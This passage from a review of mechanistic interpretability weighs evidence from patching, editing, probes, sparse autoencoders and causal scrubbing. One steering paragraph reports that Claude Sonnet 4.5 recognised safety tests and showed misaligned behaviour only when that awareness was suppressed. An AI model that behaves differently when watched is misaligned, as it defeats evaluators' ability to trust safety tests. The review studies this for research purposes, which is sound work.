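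Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The learned MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage drop in logit difference can mislead, because the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though almost nothing has changed. The warning is fair but doesn't describe this experiment well, since the logit difference averaged about 3.5 and a drop of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect this large would reliably flip the answer.

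In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. This is a good reason not to interpret it as the model's representation of location, but the limitation matters less for the comparison with ROME, which also inserts one fact at a time.

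The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the position signal, they also found it in the residual stream after layer 8, where patches produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Patches in the MLP layer did so only 4% of the time. The groups disagree about what to infer about the model from an effect that appears only under a partial patch.

In the two-coordinate example, someone could also describe the activation as two diagonal signals whose effects on the output cancel. For a = (1, 0), these are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which add 1.5 and −1.5 to the logit difference. The patch changes only one signal, so they no longer cancel. The algebra gives no reason to prefer the description with a dormant coordinate. Makelov and colleagues concede this, and admit that they have no definition of the true explanation. They prefer the dormant-coordinate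 description because strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, because the effect appears even with random weights, and because it would be surprising if every MLP layer along the way took part. They also assume that heads and MLP layers are the right units for an explanation. They grant that "illusory" is much harder to defend if an explanation may mix activations from different components.

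The random-weight result is the most persuasive of these reasons because it shows that the method finds a direction whether or not there is learned structure. A simpler check is to compare the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Training a direction for its effect may therefore exaggerate it, even where the representation is real.

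The choice of label makes little difference for editing, because under either description, editing a layer can change the answer even when patching that layer's whole activation does not.

### Editing random heads

Makelov and colleagues explain why edits might succeed in many places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch tested whether they do for truthfulness, a behaviour broader than a single fact. They examined an earlier claim that truthfulness is localized to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned language model. The earlier researchers had trained a small classifier on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, chosen the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and added to each chosen head's output the average difference between its activations on truthful and false answers.

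Wang and Veitch first repeated this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads led to much better scores on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as strong support for the localization.

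But the comparison was biased against the random heads. The edit and the choice of heads both came from the same activation statistics, so a head with a poor classifier also got a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, and in many cases the random sets did too.

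Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so they also trained edits for 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as full fine-tuning, though none of those heads had an accurate classifier. The originally chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

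Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone gives little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. They also suggest that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. A trained edit can add a new influence at a head that had nothing to do with truthfulness, so edits could succeed at random heads even if a few other heads control truthfulness in the unedited model. The experiment tested one behaviour in one model, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit is not a reliable guide to where a behaviour is encoded.

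A study that uses an edit to confirm a localization should therefore compare it with edits of the same size at random locations, optimised with as much effort. If the edit at the proposed location works no better, it shows only that the model's output can be controlled from there. Even if it works clearly better, the reason could be that the location is convenient for intervention, as the early layers seem to be for ROME.

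### Patching weights

*Weight Patching*, a 2026 proposal by Sun and colleagues, aims at storage directly. It requires two models with the same architecture, one of which has learned something that the other lacks. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, copies the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, and measures how much of the difference this restores:

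effect = (F patched − F base) / (F trained − F base)

If, in a hypothetical case, F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.35 after copying that component's weights, the copy restores a quarter of the difference.

Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following, using base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks had requirements that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or without commas. For components in the earlier part of the model, F measured how closely the internal state at a chosen layer matched a direction that represents the instruction. They also ran an activation-patching version, which copied a component's activation, instead of its weights, between the two models.

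On the capital-letters task in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying the early neurons' weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons store much of what instruction tuning added, while the heads collect and pass on the result.

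Weight patching avoids one weakness of ROME as a test of storage, because it copies weights from ordinary training instead of searching for values that produce the desired answer. But it still has the problems of testing one component at a time. The early neurons had threshold effects, so removing a modest group could make the behaviour collapse even though no single neuron accounted for it. Testing every neuron exactly is also slow, and took about 20 days of computation in the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds but agreed on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

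The method also locates only the difference between two models. Sun and colleagues describe the components it finds as candidates that depend on which models are compared and on the size of the units copied. They limited the analysis to six tasks for which they could extract a reliable instruction direction, and they did not test factual recall. To apply the method to the Space Needle, a researcher would need a matching model that had never learned where it is. Fine-tuning a new fact into GPT-J would provide a pair, but the result would show where fine-tuning put that fact, and pretraining may put facts elsewhere.

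## Where localization has helped editing, unlearning and fine-tuning, and where it has not

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where edits to GPT-J succeed. Besides editing facts, researchers use localization to choose which weights to change to make a model forget something (unlearning) and which to train when fine-tuning it for a new task.

A fair test of any of these uses compares changing the located components with changing every component and with changing the same number of randomly chosen components. The random baseline matters because changing fewer weights can help by itself. Suppose a model reaches 60% accuracy when researchers train all of it and 70% when they train only 800 located components. If training 800 random components also gives 70%, localization contributed nothing to the improvement.

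### Editing: agreement across layers

Most language models generate text from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. It can use the text both before and after each position. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether causal tracing and the editing method MEMIT also work on two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

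As in comparable left-to-right models, restoring MLP layers had the most effect at the last subject token, in the early-to-middle layers, although the peaks were lower. Park and Jo then edited 500 Counterfact facts in every window of four adjacent layers and ranked the windows by how often the edited model produced the new answer. In LLaDA, this ranking almost matched the ranking by tracing effect, with a rank correlation (ρ) of .98. In Dream, ρ was only .33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

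These correlations are across layers, not facts, so they compare averages, as Meng and colleagues did. Even with a ρ of .98, a fact's own trace could be unrelated to how well an edit to that fact succeeds, which is the relationship Hase and colleagues tested. Park and Jo could not have tested it, since they traced one dataset and edited another. The .98 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers.

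Poor traces probably don't explain the weak result in Dream. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, each ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did (ρ = .98). In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing also identified the wrong token to edit. The effect peaked at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

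Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by testing edits directly. Others still rely on tracing. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to pick layers 9–14 of OLMo-2, 3–8 of Llama-3.1 and 12–17 of Qwen3. The paper is about the matrix C, which limits an edit's damage to other knowledge. Editors usually estimate C from Wikipedia, but Kwon and colleagues estimated it from text the model had generated. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 10.9% when C came from Wikipedia. Both versions edited the same layers, so the comparison doesn't test whether tracing is a good way to choose them, but it does show that other choices can matter a great deal.

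The diffusion models provide a similar example. When LLaDA was edited with MEMIT, it learned new one-token answers 92% of the time but four-token answers only 27% of the time. MEMIT had optimised each edit for a fully masked answer, whereas the model fills in a longer answer piece by piece. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73% without moving the edit to other layers.

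### Unlearning: which localization, and which test

Two studies of unlearning seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) found that localization can help considerably, depending on the localization method. It distinguishes methods that select components mainly by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that first identify a mechanism with predictable intermediate states. For factual recall, this mechanism looks up facts about a subject from the subject's name.

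Researchers trained models to forget or change facts about athletes' sports and facts from CounterFact, restricting the training to different sets of components. Training only the lookup components gave more robust results than output-based localization or training without localization. The changes held up better when the researchers altered the question or answer format, the models were harder to retrain on the unwanted facts, and there were fewer side effects.

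In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined methods that assign a piece of knowledge to particular parameters and update only those. They ran controlled experiments to test whether the choice of parameters causes better unlearning, judged by the trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. They concluded that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work.

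The two results can both be true. Lee and colleagues scored parameters by attribution, while Guo and colleagues started from an account of how the model recalls a fact, and the two studies also measured forgetting differently. A model can stop giving an answer because it can no longer look up the fact or because something later suppresses the result. If the model is tested only on the original question, both count as forgetting, and many sets of weights could be trained to suppress an answer. Retraining and new question formats are more likely to expose suppression, because the fact can still be recovered. Guo and colleagues' result also fits the GPT-J finding, since the localization that helped was not the kind that causal tracing provides.

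### Fine-tuning: circuits that move

Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because it changes the model in which the circuit was found. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through fine-tuning, using 15 datasets. In the main experiments, they trained each model on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

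They treated each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP layer as a component and estimated the causal effect I of every connection by patching. They combined noising and denoising to avoid missing OR gates, as some of the same researchers had proposed in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The distance a circuit moves is the total change in these effects:

circuit distance = Σ |I after training − I before training|

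Circuits moved on every task, even when the researchers used only examples that the model already answered correctly. The attention part usually moved more than the MLP part. For induction, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP layers (in units of 10⁻⁵), and for the factual questions in ZSRE, 1.20 and 0.41. But on a task about gendered pronouns, the MLP part moved slightly more.

Some of this movement may be noise. When Chen and colleagues searched for the induction circuit in the same model using two random fifths of the data, the effects of attention connections had a rank correlation of only about 0.66. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much movement appears without any training. The formula also adds up changes without dividing by the number of connections, so attention could appear to move more because these models have far more attention matrices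 than MLP matrices.

To test whether the original circuit is a useful guide, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five target tasks in three ways: training the whole model, training only the 800 components in the circuit, or training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random set. Results on the other four tasks were similar. When they varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. The gain therefore seems to come from training fewer weights.

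Chen and colleagues attribute this to the original circuit omitting components that will matter later, which the method then freezes. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the whole model first, found the circuit in the trained version, and used it to choose which components of the original model to train. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both tasks. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning really changes the circuit, since a circuit that differed only through noise should be no better as a guide. The approach is circular as a practical method, because it requires the training it is supposed to guide.

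### Why knowledge tasks may look like successes

If circuits change during training and localizations go out of date, it is unclear why many studies report that localization helps with editing and unlearning. Chen and colleagues suggest that those studies mostly concern knowledge, which MLP layers tend to hold, and that MLP circuits change little during training, so an old localization is still roughly right. They call this an "illusion of effectiveness", though by their own account localization does help with those tasks. It would be a mistake to expect the same help with tasks that depend on attention.

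They compared unlearning on one task of each kind. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and in the induction task the model must continue a repeated sequence. The table shows accuracy after unlearning, so the WMDP-Bio and induction figures should be low and the OpenBookQA figures high.

| Components trained | WMDP-Bio | OpenBookQA | Induction | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
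| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Located | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

The differences are in the predicted direction. Located components beat random ones by 2.0 and 1.6 points on the knowledge task and by 0.3 and 0.8 points on induction. But such small margins on one task of each kind cannot explain why other studies report large advantages. The WMDP-Bio scores also could not differ much, since guessing among four answers gives 25%.

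### Removing a capability by switching off heads

The clearest success comes from a study that did no training. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that a model needs for one ability but not for others. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 1,024 evaluations. They instead switched off random groups of heads and worked out each head's effect from the results:

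accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the heads switched off

Compressed sensing solves for many unknowns from few measurements when most of the unknowns are close to zero. Here it means fitting the effects with a regression that pushes most of them to zero. For mathematics, the search took 100 evaluations on 100 GSM8K problems, with about 2% of the heads set to zero in each evaluation.

Bair and colleagues then zeroed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and tested the model on the full datasets. The table gives the change in percentage points. The general score averages four language and knowledge benchmarks.

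| Heads set to zero | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five located heads | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Ablating the located heads hurts performance on mathematics far more than ablating random heads, and hurts performance on other tasks no more. Mean ablation gave similar results, with a drop of 36.3 points on GSM8K. The difference was smaller on code, where ablating five heads found with one programming benchmark lowered the score on that benchmark by 11.7 points, compared with 1.2 for random heads.

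Ablation was used both to find the heads and to test them, so some agreement was inevitable. Two results provide evidence beyond this agreement. The heads were identified on GSM8K, but ablating them hurt performance even more on the separate arithmetic dataset. Two of the heads, which together account for a 35-point drop on GSM8K, also match heads that earlier researchers had found attending to the first and second numbers in a sum.

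The specificity is partly due to selection, because Bair and colleagues removed from their lists a few heads in the first two layers that damage almost everything when switched off. They also stress that the located heads are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept them and lost most of the others performed poorly. The method could also miss backup heads, because it switches off 2% of heads at a time, so a head and its backup would be off together in only about one test in 2,500.

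The method had little success with WMDP. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found no set of heads that caused a large drop in accuracy when switched off. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced WMDP accuracy to chance, but it did the same to MMLU, a general knowledge test in a similar multiple-choice format. They infer that the head handles the format, not the hazardous knowledge. For unlearning research, this means that a WMDP score of 25%, which is chance, does not by itself show that a model has lost the knowledge.

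### What the successes have in common

Bair and colleagues localized skills in attention heads but largely failed to localize knowledge, while Chen and colleagues found the reverse. The difference makes sense if localization describes only the current model. Switching off heads leaves the other weights unchanged, so the localization cannot become outdated. Fine-tuning can lead the model to do the task elsewhere, and the heads a skill currently depends on may not be the best ones to train.

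For localization to help, the intervention also should not be able to make up for a poor location. Setting a head to zero cannot add anything new to the model, so a random head is usually a poor choice. An optimised edit can insert the desired answer at many layers, which leaves little for localization to improve. Guo and colleagues used training, but they also tested whether the unwanted facts came back, a test that is harder to pass from an arbitrary location.

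Localization does not necessarily help just because an edit removes something instead of adding it. Tracing added almost nothing to predictions of fact erasure in GPT-J, and Lee and colleagues also studied removal. The studies differ in models, tasks and localization methods all at once, so they do not show which condition matters most. One way to separate the conditions would be to fine-tune only the five mathematics heads on new problems and compare the results with those from fine-tuning five random heads. If Chen and colleagues are right, the located heads should lose most of their advantage.

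## How much credit for robustness intervention-based findings deserve

Patching, ablation and editing all change a model and measure the result, which seems to make their findings more trustworthy than those of methods that only observe it. How trustworthy they are depends on what a finding has to withstand. "Robust" can mean any of four things:

- **The result repeats.** Another researcher who follows the same procedure on a fresh sample of similar prompts gets the same answer.
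- **It survives a change of method.** The answer stays the same with another replacement value, another measure or another technique.
- **It holds on new inputs.** It is still true of prompts that differ in kind from those used to find it.
- **It supports successful action.** Someone who uses it to choose where to edit, ablate or train does better than someone who chooses without it.

A finding can be robust in one sense but not in another. Hase recalled that the average results of causal tracing replicated well, but traces of individual facts hardly predicted where edits would succeed. The IOI circuit usually gives the same name as the model on the original templates, but it no longer matches the strength of the model's preference when short added sentences repeat the correct name.

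### The argument for credit

The case for trusting patching results has four steps:

1. Patching intervenes on the model, so it measures cause and not correlation.
2. The effect does not hinge on the experimenter's choices.
3. A large effect marks a part of the mechanism, and no effect marks its absence.
4. The finding can therefore be relied on.

**Patching measures causal effects.** *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, with associations on the lowest rung, effects of interventions on the next, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case on the highest. Suppose a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse a request. The probe could be accurate even if that layer plays no part in refusing,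 because an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. Overwriting the probed layer's activations and rerunning the model can rule this out. A researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

Patching measures a causal effect, but only that of one replacement on one measure over one set of prompts. This is narrower than the claim that a circuit does the task. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence from ablating a circuit as "not yet a unique localisation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the stronger claim: the chosen components cover every causal route, patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the measure reflects the behaviour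 in question. Wang and colleagues' own completeness test counted against the first assumption for the IOI circuit.

**The effect does not depend on the experimenter's choices.** Some findings pass this test. Gong and colleagues could identify the IOI backup heads almost equally well with each of four replacement values. A defender can also argue that a score can change with the ablation and still be reliable, because each ablation measures something different, just as the boiling point of water is reliable even though it changes with air pressure.

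This defence doesn't work when one of the answers is known to be wrong. Geng and colleagues took models built to contain a known circuit, swapped some of its connections for others, and checked which version scored better. In one of these models, the altered circuit scored better in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation, but in only 1.1% under resampling. The altered circuits that won under zero ablation agreed with the model on new prompts 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the true circuit did. That model is an extreme case, but it shows that the choice of ablation can decide whether a researcher recognises the right mechanism.

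It is easier to defend the claim that a component with a large patching effect is part of the mechanism than the claim that a component with no effect is not. If patching a whole component reliably changes the answer, and the researcher has ruled out general damage to the model, the component matters on those prompts. Rushing and Nanda add that important heads should usually stand out even when self-repair shrinks their scores. But this reasoning holds only for whole components. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction with a strong effect even in an MLP layer whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

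The claim that a component plays no role if patching it has no effect is much weaker, because a backup component can hide its role. Experiments that patch one component at a time cannot establish that claim.

Even if all the preceding claims were true, they would not show that an intervention-based finding holds for new inputs or identifies which weights to change. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues say that an intervention entitles a researcher to claim that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Using the finding to choose which weights to change requires a further assumption, that the place where an activation matters is also the best place to change weights. Causal tracing in GPT-J is a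 counterexample to that assumption.

If patching a whole component has a large effect, and the effect persists under several reasonable ablations, the component very probably matters on prompts like those tested.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders under the same tests

Patching results have failed some demanding tests, but that matters less if the alternatives fail them too. The main alternatives are probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each of the model's activations from a few of those features. Researchers hope the features correspond to concepts the model uses.

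SAE features have not held up well when the method changes. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is only mild evidence against SAEs, since a larger dictionary should contain some extra features. But features from the larger SAE could also be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which is more troubling because it suggests that neither dictionary contains the model's basic units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features but still accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, just as good faithfulness is weak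 evidence that a circuit is correct.

Ordinary linear probes did much better on new inputs than probes built on SAE features. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both kinds to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The training set included four kinds of jailbreak, and the test set included two other kinds and requests from different datasets. The linear probes were nearly perfect on the test set. Probes limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

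The SAEs helped the researchers notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences may have helped the linear probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could spot such patterns about as well.

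Researchers claimed less for probes than for patching, so it would be wrong to conclude that probes passed the tests that patching failed. A probe for harmful requests only has to read a property from the activations, while the IOI circuit is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small finds a name. When researchers have used probes to localize a behaviour, the results have been no better than those of patching. Probes were used to choose the 16 attention heads that supposedly held truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, and Wang and Veitch found that well-trained edits to random heads often worked equally well. Joshi and colleagues also mention cases in which a probe was accurate but pushing activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

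The clearest practical success among these methods comes from steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations or subtracts one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the case. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering at this. Intervening on activations deserves credit for the result, but the result did not depend on finding a circuit or tracing a fact.

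### What researchers conclude

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) criticize all three approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They regard probes as correlational, describe serious limitations of SAEs, and point out that circuits often have low faithfulness and that backup behaviour complicates ablation. They also warn that researchers too often treat hypotheses as conclusions. The most demanding test they recommend for an explanation is using it to beat other methods at a practical task.

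Google DeepMind's team gives more credit to simple methods that start with a definite question. Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort away from SAEs after the probing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers who know what they want to study to build a dataset for it and try prompting, probes and steering before more complicated methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

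This preference for hypothesis-driven methods over SAEs does not extend to circuits found by patching. The DeepMind post lists GPT-2 small among models too far from current systems to be a generally useful setting, because researchers may study quirks that do not generalise. That objection would apply to the IOI circuit however well it scored. Joshi and colleagues come closer to ranking patching above SAEs, since they place ablation evidence one level above the usual evidence for SAE features. But they are ranking types of evidence, and they also cite circuits that break down on new inputs.

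*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses causal tracing as its example of an incomplete explanation. Tracing may identify a real pathway for a fact while missing others that contribute to the same answer. The review concludes that a clear gap remains between explaining a model and reliably controlling it.

Others object to judging interpretability mainly by practical results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if every method has to beat simpler alternatives, work will survive because it won the comparison rather than because it produced understanding. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a practical test can also test understanding, for example when researchers try to discover a goal that someone else has secretly trained into a model. Joshi and colleagues object instead that success on a test task doesn't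 show when the method will keep working. The objections are compatible. Researchers need to compare a method with simpler ones to claim that it is useful, but they can test a claim about how a model works by checking its predictions on new inputs.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. They examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness where they should have stated an assumption. The proposal is sensible, but the audit is sometimes harsh. It records no falsifiability test for the IOI paper, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported the ones they found. A second audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders saw only titles,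 abstracts and publication details, so it cannot show what the methods sections disclose.

### Stricter tests

Most tests of a circuit ask only whether its components are enough to do the task. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced, also tests what each component is supposed to compute. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram in which each part of the model computes something definite, such as the position of the repeated name. The test then works back from the output:

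1. If the explanation calls a part of the model irrelevant, replace its activation with one from a random prompt.
2. If a part is relevant, replace its activation with one from another prompt on which it should compute the same thing. For a part that tracks only the position of the repeated name, the new prompt must have the same position but can have different names.
3. Do the same for everything that feeds into that part.
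4. Compare the model's performance with its performance before the replacements.

If an explanation is right, replacing the information it treats as irrelevant should not change the model's behaviour. For example, someone might claim that the S-Inhibition Heads send only a position signal. Wang and colleagues found that randomising the name signal while keeping the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. That preserves 69% of the logit difference, and the 31% loss would show that the name signal matters too.

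On this test, Variengien's version of the IOI circuit kept only 22% of the logit difference. A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it gets a perfect score but explains nothing. The score is therefore informative only when reported with how much the explanation leaves out.

Testing on held-out inputs is a simpler check, but some of these tests are harder than others. Geng and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on 100 new prompts of the same type, which mainly guards against overfitting to particular names. Smith and colleagues used a harder test, holding out whole kinds of jailbreak. The equivalent for a circuit would be to find it on some sentence forms and test it on others, as Nainani and colleagues did when they added mentions of "Mary".

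Random-location controls test whether intervening at the proposed location has more effect than intervening elsewhere. They require equal effort at each location and enough random locations that the proposed one is unlikely to come first by chance. If the proposed location is nothing special, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it would come first half the time against one random location but only one time in 20 against 19. The controls should also match the proposed location in other ways, such as depth in the model, or the test may only show that some layers are easier to intervene on.

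Sampling error is a separate problem, especially if researchers keep adding prompts until a result looks convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical tests for causal claims that are "anytime-valid", meaning their error guarantees hold no matter when researchers stop adding prompts. These guarantees help show that a result will repeat, but a badly chosen ablation can produce the same misleading result every time.

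### Published circuits as answer keys

How much credit published circuits deserve matters beyond the original papers, because researchers use those circuits to evaluate new methods. Conmy and colleagues, for example, judged ACDC partly by how much of the known circuits it recovered. If a published circuit is incomplete, this kind of evaluation penalizes a method for finding the missing components. Suppose a circuit has 30 heads and the published version lists 26. A perfect method would return all 30, and the evaluation would count four of them as mistakes.

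*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) reports several such problems from a test of whether an AI system could work out what the parts of a circuit do. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the circuit's components and 20 prompts, and could run patching experiments, inspect attention patterns and write new prompts. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those in six published analyses. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step did about as well.

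Some of the disagreements came from flaws in the answer key. One published circuit for the IOI task in Pythia-160M labels head 2.6 a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues found that, on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That may not contradict its role on IOI prompts, but the label describes the head poorly in general. The key for GPT-2 small was also shorter than the original circuit. It had 18 heads in six groups, which is Wang and colleagues' 26 heads minus the eight backup heads. A system graded against it would get no credit for explaining self-repair.

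Agreement with the key could also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the main groups and most of their heads correctly, but wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the Duplicate Token Heads. During the actual task, it never mentioned recognising the circuit.

One test mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to see how much the agent relied on evidence. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent did not answer from memory alone. The earlier stability is ambiguous, because the agent could have been remembering the circuit or detecting what remained of the real pattern.

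Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output little. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it writes, and averaged the two changes in output to get a distance between the heads. They then used a standard clustering score, which runs from −1 to 1 (higher is better), to measure whether heads were closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

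| Task | Published groups | Random groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.24 | −0.13 |

The published groups beat random ones on all five tasks, which is good evidence that the researchers' classes of heads reflect something real. But the scores are low in absolute terms, so the boundaries between classes are not sharp. The distance also misses differences between heads that the model hardly uses, since swapping them changes little whatever they do.

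Models built to contain a known circuit are better for testing circuit-finding methods. In Geng and colleagues' ten such models, the built-in circuit matched the model's answers on new prompts at least 97% of the time. The published IOI circuit did about as well, but the docstring circuit usually gave different answers from its model, so a method that failed to reproduce it might have found a better circuit.
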